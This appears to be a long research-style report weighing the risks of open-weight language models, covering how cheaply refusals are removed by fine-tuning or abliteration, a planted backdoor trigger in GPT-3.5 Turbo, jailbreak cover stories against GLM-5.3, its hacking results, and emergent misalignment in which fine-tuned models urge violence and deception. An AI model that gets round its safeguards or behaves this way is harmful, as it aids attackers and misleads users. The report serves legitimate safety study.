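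Most of these benefits require open weights, and only a few require a model without refusals. A hospital, for example, can analyse its records with a model that refuses to explain nerve agents. Security testers and people who simulate abuse or terrorism have a stronger case for using unrestricted models. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but he is no better able than his critics to observe how people use the models on private computers. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology quoted in the same report, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards do not outweigh the risks. Kapoor and colleagues admit that the size of the economic benefits is also largely undocumented, so both sides would struggle to meet a demand for proof.

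Andrew Arditi's research led to abliteration, but he does not fully side with Weidmann. In 2024 he and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing that part made models much more compliant. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker in November 2026. He reportedly wants research into a middle way between models that the developer controls completely and models with almost no restrictions, so that people could customise a model without removing every safeguard. But anyone who has the weights can keep modifying the model beyond that point, and Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard would survive enough fine-tuning.

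### When missing evidence is informative

Much of the case for a small risk rests on the absence of documented harm. How much that absence is worth depends on how likely investigators were to notice the harm. Let *q* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a certain kind of misuse is going on, and *p* the probability that investigators would have found it if it were. If they find nothing, and would never raise a false alarm, the probability that it is going on becomes

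q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + (1 − q)]

Suppose *q*, the probability that misuse occurred, is 50 per cent before investigators look for it. If they would have found the misuse nine times out of ten, finding none lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. If they would have found it only one time in ten, finding none barely lowers the probability, to 47 per cent.

A successful chemical attack would be very hard to miss, so the fact that none has been traced to an altered model is evidence about completed attacks, but much weaker evidence about attacks still being planned. A phishing victim may report the loss but cannot know whether the fraudster used an open-weight model, a closed one or neither. Total losses would show a very large increase in fraud, but not its cause.

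Sexual deepfakes are unusually visible because the images circulate, victims recognise themselves, and the tailored model may be on a public hub under the victim's name. The contrast with phishing may therefore reflect what researchers can observe as well as how much harm the models add. This does not prove that there is widespread undetected AI phishing, but it is a reason to interpret "no evidence of added risk" differently for each kind of misuse.

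Kapoor and colleagues want convincing evidence of added risk before governments intervene. Forecasters reply that a government could not correct a mistake later, because released weights cannot be recalled. Weidmann thinks a monopoly on unrestricted models would be permanent too, so caution alone does not settle whether allowing release or restricting it would be the worse mistake.

### What changes as open models improve

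The six steps do not inherently favour openness, and the answers can change. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models, and they assumed that defenders would continue to have and use better tools.

Open models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2024 verdict on hacking needs to be reassessed. In September 2026 Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on known flaws in web browsers. According to Stokel-Walker, it produced working attack code in 12 per cent of attempts, and in separate tests it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. Software companies have usually repaired known flaws, so people who install updates promptly are safer than the 12 per cent figure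 suggests. Security researchers also told NPR that companies with the best closed models may still find and fix flaws before attackers with open models can exploit them. But AISI found that closed models' lead in hacking is a matter of months, and the Hugging Face incident shows that defenders cannot always use the better models.

Better safeguards on closed models would also make open models look riskier by comparison, even if the open models did not change. When Qi and colleagues could remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, a criminal could get little from an open-weight model that OpenAI's paying customers could not get too. OpenAI is now closing that service, which widens the difference between what open and closed models will do.

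This method cannot test one part of the forecast. Kapoor and colleagues assess deliberate misuse of known kinds, and they acknowledge that their framework does not cover unforeseen risks or weigh benefits against harms. Chan and colleagues also feared that well-meaning people would release models they had not tested properly, and finding no additional criminals would not rule that out.

### Where the two sides part

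The forecasters and their critics disagree on six points.

| Point | The forecast | The doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheaper retraining draws in people who would otherwise not have tried | Retraining or writing text is a small part of what many crimes cost |
| Added ability | A retrained model can coach people through work they could not do alone | The internet and jailbroken closed models already give much of the same help |
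| Accident | Well-meaning people release harmful models because they cannot afford to test them | The marginal-risk framework covers only deliberate misuse and gives no answer |
| Spread | Altered models multiply, and nobody can withdraw them | Many copies may go unused or serve legitimate research |
| Actual harm | Misuse grows as models improve | The evidence of added harm is strong for sexual deepfakes and weak for several other kinds of misuse |
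| Detectability | Evaluators fall behind, and private misuse leaves few traces | Hubs can find models that people advertise for abuse, and filters and platforms can stop some of the output |

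## What it costs to retrain a model for harm, and what the retraining adds

A retrained model helps with a crime only if it agrees to help and the help works. The chance of useful help is therefore a product:

P(useful help) = P(complies) × P(help works, given that it complies)

Retraining might raise compliance, competence or both. Compliance turns out to be very cheap. Competence costs more, and how much more is still unclear.

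### The price of compliance

The best-known figure comes from Qi and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that they had retrained a model for harm with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights on a hundred harmful examples and, separately, on ten examples that had no harmful content but taught the model to put obedience first.

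Each model answered the 330 test requests before and after training, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how badly it broke the developers' rules. The table gives the share of answers rated 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
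| 10 obedience examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about pictures) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

OpenAI charged $0.20 for training on the ten harmful examples. That excludes the researchers' time, but they had little to prepare. Llama-2 needed only five weight updates.

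OpenAI's filter for training data stopped none of this. Qi and colleagues tried other filters on the hundred harmful examples. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17 per cent of the requests and 21 per cent of the answers, while GPT-4 flagged all hundred examples, so a better filter was possible. But none of the tools they tried flagged the obedience examples, which contained no openly harmful content.

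Adding examples of refusals to the training data worked better. Mixing a hundred refusals with the hundred harmful examples cut the rate from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. With the obedience examples, adding ten refusals cut it from 87.3 to 13.0 per cent. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can require this mixture, but nobody can impose it on a person with a downloaded model. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo that made it comply when a request ended in three nonsense words. The model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2 per cent of ordinary harmful requests and to 63.3 per cent of those with the trigger.

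Training on ordinary instructions damaged the model's safeguards unevenly, and it complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Other researchers have since studied this accidental damage much more closely.

These models are obsolete, but newer ones have not proved much harder to alter. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four open-weight models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. They collected 390 unsafe questions in 13 categories, trained the models to answer them, then tested the models on 1,900 other questions. With LoRA, training on one example per category (13 in all) made three of the four models much less safe. Using more than five examples per category made little further difference.

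Google's Gemma 2 was the exception. It withstood five of the six methods, so a developer's choices can make a model more resistant. But this gives the public limited protection, because an attacker can try the sixth method or choose another model. Retraining the altered models to refuse again worked only partly and often made them somewhat less capable. Repeated rounds of attack and repair made both harder.

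Larger models cost more to alter. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used abliteration to remove GLM-5.3's refusals for Anthropic's tests of the model. In a blog post about the tests, *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) puts the work at about 2,200 hours on AI chips, or $4,400. A team that had done it before would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. The altered model refused 2 to 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90 per cent for the original.

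Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Altered versions still appeared online within days of the release, so most people who want one don't even have to pay the $1,200. They do have to rent data-centre machines to run it, because GLM-5.3 is far too large for a laptop.

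### Why a model without refusals knows nothing new

A developer first trains a language model on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns chemistry, programming and much else. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data and does not erase the knowledge the model would need to answer the requests it refuses. In *The Open-Weight Problem*, an introduction for policymakers, Kim (2026) calls this training "a thin behavioral layer" on top of the knowledge.

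The experiments on removing refusals support this account. Ten examples cannot contain instructions for 330 unrelated tasks, so what Qi and colleagues' models wrote about those tasks must have come from the original training. Abliteration is even clearer evidence because it gives the model no new text to learn facts from.

This also limits how much a figure such as 88.8 per cent shows about danger. GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the rules, and an answer can break them badly while giving instructions that would fail. Of the quantities in the formula above, Qi and colleagues measured only compliance, so their result is consistent with almost any level of competence, including a very low one.

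Compliance and competence may not be completely separate. Zhang and colleagues found that some altered models scored around one or two points higher on ordinary tests than the originals. They suggest that safety training had suppressed some abilities, but gains this small could be chance.

### What abliteration takes away

Removing refusals can also make a model worse. HuiHui AI, which publishes many abliterated models, offers a version of Qwen3.5-27B that people have downloaded about 216,000 times. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to medicine, however, the original answers 84.4 per cent of the questions correctly and the abliterated version 83.8 per cent, a difference small enough to be noise.

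The loss is larger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose popular answers are wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The score falls from 40.3 to 34.5 per cent under one scoring method and from 58.3 to 51.4 per cent under another. Arditi's team saw a similar pattern in 2024. Perhaps a model that has lost its tendency to refuse also becomes more likely to agree with common misconceptions, but nobody has established the cause.

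HuiHui AI describes its own method as crude, and more careful work may do less damage. Anthropic's researchers found no drop on science questions after they abliterated GLM-5.3. The damage from fine-tuning also varies by method. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, LoRA needed the fewest harmful examples but lowered the four models' average score on ordinary tasks the most, from 74.7 to 68.5, mainly because the models followed instructions less well. Four of the other methods changed the score by about one point or less.

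Short exam questions may understate how much ability a model loses when an attacker retrains it. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. If the model's accuracy on each step falls from 99 to 98 per cent, the share of attempts it completes falls from about 61 to about 36 per cent. A loss too small to notice on an exam could therefore matter a great deal in a long attack, although a person checking the work along the way would catch some mistakes.

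### Training a model to be more able

Someone who wants a model to do something new has to teach it. This can be easy with an image model, which can learn an unfamiliar face from photographs of one person. Dangerous knowledge and technical skill are harder to teach.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts to make them more likely. For biology, they gathered tasks related to creating a threat and let the model search the web. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

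The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might marginally raise the biological abilities of open models, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

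This is good evidence about what hobbyists could have done with gpt-oss in 2025. OpenAI had better training software and more expertise than almost any attacker, and its model still fell short of the threshold. But OpenAI had an interest in the result because it wanted to release the model. Its comparison with earlier open models also becomes less reassuring if every developer makes the same one. If each new open model is 5 per cent more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best open model is 63 per cent more capable.

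*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by AISI, EleutherAI and Oxford, filtered texts about biological threats out of models' training data. According to Kim, the resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights, did little better than guessing on questions about such threats, and their general abilities did not suffer. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens of biological-threat documents, but the models still scored well below an unfiltered one. A token is a word or part of a word, so this was perhaps 225 million words, or more than two thousand long books. Qi and colleagues had removed refusals with ten examples. Even allowing for the differences between the models, this comparison is the best available measure of how much harder it is to add knowledge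 than to expose knowledge a model already has.

Filtering leaves a serious gap, because the models could still use dangerous information that someone placed in the prompt or a search tool retrieved. An attacker may therefore be able to supply the missing documents without training the model on them. None of the defences in the study held up against fine-tuning and retrieval together. The study's models were also small. Filtering cannot help with unfiltered models that people have already downloaded, and it would be harder to apply to hacking, because a model learns much of what hacking requires from ordinary programming.

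GLM-5.3 shows that further training can add a great deal of hacking skill to an existing model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after the initial training on text. Z.ai started from the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and added practice at finding flaws in software. In one of Anthropic's tests, on 100 tasks that involve taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.2 succeeded at none and GLM-5.3 at 4 per cent. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute found the new model's ability to write attack code to be more than twice its predecessor's.

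Z.ai is a large company with its own researchers, so this does not show that an ordinary user could do the same. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss hacking practice and got much less from it. The difference may be due to the size and quality of the base model or to the amount of practice. If the base model matters most, users will be able to add more skill as developers release better base models.

### What open models can already do

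Open models' own hacking skill has risen quickly. AISI estimates that they trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, based on two results from July 2026. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

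AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer tests. A model may also stall there because it loses track of a long task, even if it knows how to hack. AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. The open models were also cheaper, with one long run on the network costing about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

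The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate by another method. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff placed models and tasks on one scale, so that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rated models' ability and tasks' difficulty on the same scale, choosing the values that best fitted the models' results across many tests. A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in general ability, a lag of six months.

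A model that lags by a few months can still do much worse on the hardest tasks. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model must turn each flaw into an attack and earns partial credit for every stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced two months earlier.

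CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks that stated no criminal purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit that tests models, and none of SaferAI's biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it.

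The original GLM-5.2 refused hardly any of this kind of work, so retraining had little refusal to remove. An attacker who describes the job as a technical exercise gets the same help from the original as from an uncensored copy. CAISI did not test an uncensored copy, and it treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

Partial credit can make a model look more dangerous than it is. CAISI scored Kimi K3, a Chinese model, at 32 per cent on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2. But when the US and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, it did not use any of the 41 flaws to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, notes that the best closed models did so with an average of 20 flaws, and suggests that people might be more alarmed about open models than the threat warrants.

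GLM-5.3 has weakened that reassurance. In Anthropic's tests, it produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, a 12 per cent success rate that excludes partial successes. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, produced 56. The difference of six could easily be chance. In a separate day-long session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A researcher spent less than an hour directing it.

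Reported scores for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark vary widely. Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, while CAISI reported 61.1 per cent and Anthropic 12 per cent. CAISI's figure does not contradict Anthropic's, because CAISI gave partial credit and took the best of three attempts at each flaw. CAISI and Anthropic also broadly agree about the lag. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, and Mythos Preview was about four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

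Longer attacks remain difficult for GLM-5.3. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Anthropic also measured how much removing GLM-5.3's refusals adds. Its researchers ran each method of getting round them 50 times in a simulated setting. With a false cover story, the unaltered model complied 64 per cent of the time, and with another prompting trick 92 per cent. After abliteration it complied every time. (Fifty successes out of fifty still leave room for a true refusal rate of up to about 6 per cent.) If the 12 per cent success rate applied in every case, the formula would give

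cover story: 0.64 × 0.12 ≈ 0.08

abliteration: 1.00 × 0.12 = 0.12

This comparison is only a rough illustration because the two rates come from different tests. It suggests that abliteration makes useful help about one and a half times as likely as a lie does, though the lie is free, and barely more likely than the better trick does. Z.ai's own training made a bigger difference by producing a model that could complete attacks its predecessor could not. The same tricks failed on Claude with its safeguards on, but a criminal could have used the unaltered GLM-5.3 instead.

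This evidence doesn't show how often criminals have used the model. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. That is a short time for someone to carry out an attack and for others to discover it and trace the software behind it.

### What would settle it

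These tests measure either which requests a model complies with or what it can do alone or with an expert. The forecast is about people who would fail without help. A trial to test it would randomly assign such people to five groups, give them a safe substitute for a dangerous task, and count how many succeeded. The substitute could be breaking into an isolated network or completing a harmless laboratory procedure of similar difficulty.

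| Group | What its members may use |
|---|---|
| A | The internet, without an AI model |
| B | A closed chatbot and any jailbreak they can find |
| C | An open-weight model as its developer released it |
| D | The same model without its refusals |
| E | The same model without refusals, after an outsider has trained it for the task on a fixed budget |

The difference between D and C is what removing refusals adds, and the difference between E and D is what further training adds. To find the marginal risk of the retrained model, the researchers would subtract the higher of A's and B's success rates from E's. To reliably detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, they would need about 200 people in each group, or a thousand in all.

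The budget for group E matters most for the forecast. If training that cost a few hundred dollars raised success well above group D's, Chan and colleagues would be right that cheap fine-tuning gives small groups abilities they lacked. If the same increase cost millions, users would mostly be removing refusals, and the abilities would come from the companies that publish the weights. Researchers would have to repeat the trial for each new generation of models, because a better base model could change the result within months.

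## Whether harmless fine-tuning makes models harmful by accident

A small firm that fine-tunes a model on its customer emails may weaken the model's refusals and never find out, whereas a criminal who removes them deliberately knows roughly what the resulting model will do. On one view, accidental weakening is the more common danger, because far more people want to improve a chatbot than to make one dangerous.

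*SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, uses the term "unintentional adversary" for someone whose training accidentally makes a model produce more harmful material. Under its strict definition, this person uses the standard training method and harmless data, either ordinary or specific to a field, and does not know what the developer tried to remove from the model.

The damage is also easy to miss, because the original developer tested the model before it was fine-tuned. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), who present *SafeTune*, a software library for measuring and repairing such damage, therefore argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to find it. But that person normally checks only whether the model got better at its task, and a test of invoice sorting won't reveal that the model now helps with fraud. A single safety test is not enough either, because fine-tuned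 versions of the same model can do well on one safety test and badly on another.

Researchers have reported several kinds of damage, which differ in who might get hurt. A model with weaker refusals complies with more harmful requests, but somebody has to make the request. A model that gives more toxic answers may abuse a user who has done nothing wrong. A broadly malicious model recommends violence or deception in reply to innocent questions on unrelated subjects. ("Malicious" describes the answers here, not anything the model wants.)

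### Toxic answers after harmless training

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) measured how often small open-weight models from Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote hateful text. The researchers tested 28 models on 2,400 prompts. A thousand were a random sample from a standard collection, another thousand were severely toxic, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. A separate model rated the first 50 tokens of each answer from 0 to 1 for hate speech, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic.

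They first compared raw models with the chat versions their developers had made from them. Then they fine-tuned the chat versions with LoRA on Dolly's 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. Finally, for each chat model, they tested two versions that other people had altered and shared on Hugging Face. The table shows the percentage of toxic answers.

| Model | Raw | Developer's chat version | After Dolly | Shared versions |
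|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 (uncensored), 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 5.5 (Chinese), 4.0 (German) |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 6.7, 2.4 (customer support) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.8 (abliterated), 0.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | not public | 3.5 | 6.6 | 10.0, 3.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not public | 3.9 | 6.4 | 4.8 (Italian), 3.6 (Japanese) |

The developers' own training had made all four Llama and Gemma models less toxic. The same comparison is not possible for the Phi models because Microsoft has not released the raw versions. Fine-tuning on Dolly then made five of the six chat models more toxic. The largest change was in Gemma-2B, whose share of toxic outputs on the severely toxic prompts rose from 1.5 to 14.6 per cent.

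Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Fine-tuning may erase some of the developer's safety training, so that a model drifts back towards its raw version, or the model may pick up patterns from the new data. In the second case, different models should end up at similar rates. The figures fit this explanation slightly better, though six models are too few to settle the question. The six chat models' rates ranged from 0.6 to 6.3 per cent before training on Dolly and narrowed to between 5.8 and 8.8 per cent after it. Gemma-2B also ended up well above its raw version, which the loss of safety training alone would not explain.

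The shared versions are less alarming. Toxicity rose in eight of the twelve and fell in four, but it rose by more than two percentage points in only three, one of which had been deliberately uncensored. People had downloaded the twelve more than 60,000 times in the previous month. About two-thirds of those downloads were of the Chinese version of Llama 3.1, whose overall rate was not credibly different from the original's. The Chinese version did worse than the original on the severely toxic prompts, while the German version did better. None of the twelve came with safety test results, so users could not tell whether the version they downloaded was more or less toxic than the original.

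The abliterated Gemma's toxicity was only 0.8 per cent, against 0.6 per cent for the original. Removing its refusals did not make the model abusive, so a toxicity test cannot replace a refusal test.

These models are now obsolete, and the researchers chose them for their popularity rather than at random. Hawkins also worked at Google DeepMind at the time, although the results hardly favour Google. Its Gemma models were the least toxic before fine-tuning, but their toxicity rose the most after fine-tuning on Dolly.

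### Why ordinary examples can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model on ordinary instructions makes it comply with more harmful requests, but researchers still dispute the cause. One explanation is that refusal depends on a few directions among the model's weights, and that training for any other purpose disturbs them. Seth and colleagues note that other researchers could not cleanly separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect ability. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage, and that the damage depended on whether the training taught the model to stop refusing.

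The damage also depends on details that few hobbyists would check. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers hundreds of small models that researchers fine-tuned on similar harmless data in nine languages. The effect on safety varied with both the training language and the test language, and was largely unrelated to changes in general ability. Someone who adapts a model for one language and tests its safety in another may therefore miss the damage, and good performance on ordinary tasks doesn't show that the model is still safe.

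A test that only counts refusals can also miss this harm. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on Dolly still refused many harmful requests, but when it did answer, it sometimes produced death threats and sexual insults, which the original never did. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that fine-tuning sometimes leaves a model so incoherent that its safety score means little.

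Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken the filters meant to catch harmful requests and answers. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), training one such filter on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, raised the success rate of attacks against it from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model behaves harmfully on subjects that its fine-tuning did not cover. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each paired with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity.

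In control experiments, GPT-4o did not give such answers after the same kind of training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. So neither fine-tuning in general nor insecure code by itself was enough to cause them.

How often the fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

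The best-known explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model could already imitate. A language model learns from the writing of many kinds of people. A helpful programmer rarely hands over flawed code without a warning, whereas a malicious one might do so often. Suppose the odds that the model writes like the malicious programmer start at 1 to 1,000, and that each training example is ten times as likely to come from that programmer as from the helpful one. After three examples, the odds are

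(1 / 1,000) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1

or even, and they apply to every subject, because the examples have changed the estimate of who is writing. Real fine-tuning adjusts weights gradually and does not follow this rule, and thousands of examples produced bad answers only some of the time. But the calculation does account for the security class. A helpful teacher would also write flawed code on request, so those examples give no evidence of malice.

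Several teams have found patterns of internal activity that seem to correspond to such a character, and have used them to steer the model's behaviour. Domingues and colleagues list two other explanations, one based on the intent the data imply and the other on the training process. They point out that supporters of each explanation have used different data and models, so nobody has tested the explanations against one another.

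Training on bad advice made models misaligned more often than training on insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a forum post by Ed and Anna about their follow-up research, describes fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights then gave misaligned answers to general questions 18 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a coding version of the same model trained on insecure code. All nine models they tested were affected, including one with only half a billion weights. Training an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to cause the misalignment.

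Later studies found a similar difference. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates of 27 to 35 per cent after training on the same three kinds of advice. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code has had the effect only in versions built for programming.

A commenter on Ed and Anna's post objected that neither experiment had demonstrated broad misalignment. On the questions fixed in advance, Betley's model scored 5.7 per cent, but a version of GPT-4o that had only learned to accept harmful requests scored 5.2 per cent. The commenter also argued that going from bad medical advice to other bad advice is a fairly short step. Ed and Anna replied that a model has generalised a long way if it learns to recommend the wrong vitamin and then suggests murdering a husband.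 They and the commenter disagree partly about what "broad" means, but the comparison with the 5.2 per cent is a serious problem for anyone who cites the 20 per cent figure alone.

### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had each model complete every sentence three times. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and defined emergent misalignment as a statistically significant difference between the two:

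Δ = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

This subtracts any harm that fine-tuning on code does anyway. Each open model went through the experiment twice, with a different random starting point each time. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 open models, seven became misaligned in neither run, three in one run, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B in both. Those two each have more than 200 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary home computer.

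The misalignment usually appeared late. In its first run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 per cent of the new coding skill by step 8 of 40 and still showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. GPT-4o's users can't stop OpenAI's training partway, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the size of each weight update to 3 per cent of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

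Their conclusion that the problem is avoidable overtraining holds less well for models trained on bad advice. All 12 open models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, typically less than halfway through training. None could be stopped early enough to avoid misalignment and still keep 90 per cent of what it had learned. Even for code, a finding of "no significant misalignment" could mean that the test missed a small amount. Given adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

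It may also be a mistake to treat emergent misalignment as a single condition. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately: abuse, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and flattery. They excluded questions on the subject of the training, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

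Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's deception rate rises from 60 to 77 per cent, for example, Δ is 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43. The average across all behaviours and datasets ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. (Ministral also became less capable, which may explain part of its score.)

Models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. Of 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average score of zero on those questions across the eight models, although it made discrimination noticeably worse. Research teams may therefore disagree about how common emergent misalignment is partly because they asked different questions. Schreiber and Goldstein saw larger effects in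 larger models. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and effect, but their largest model had only 70 billion weights.

As a control for 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones, and misalignment was close to zero. A well-meaning user who fine-tunes on sound medical advice should therefore not expect a harmful model, though there is more reason to worry if the user collects thousands of bad answers without reading them. There are unusual exceptions, since other researchers have produced misalignment with examples that look innocuous individually, such as unconventional aesthetic preferences.

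### Fine-tunes taken from Hugging Face

Experiments like these show only what can happen to a model. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested a small group of the models people download. In January 2026 they ranked recent text models with 1 to 2 billion weights by how many altered versions Hugging Face listed, and collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of the top four. They kept the 1,298 whose descriptions mentioned fine-tuning or safety, then used a language model to check whether each description explained the task, method, training data and any safety measures or intentions. Only 147 of the descriptions mentioned safety.

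From the better-documented models, the researchers hand-picked a varied set and kept those based on Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-1.7B, which left 11 versions made by outsiders. The sample is not random, because careless uploaders rarely write good descriptions and the researchers deliberately included unsafe models. Han and Takahashi say that their averages do not estimate the rate of damage on the hub.

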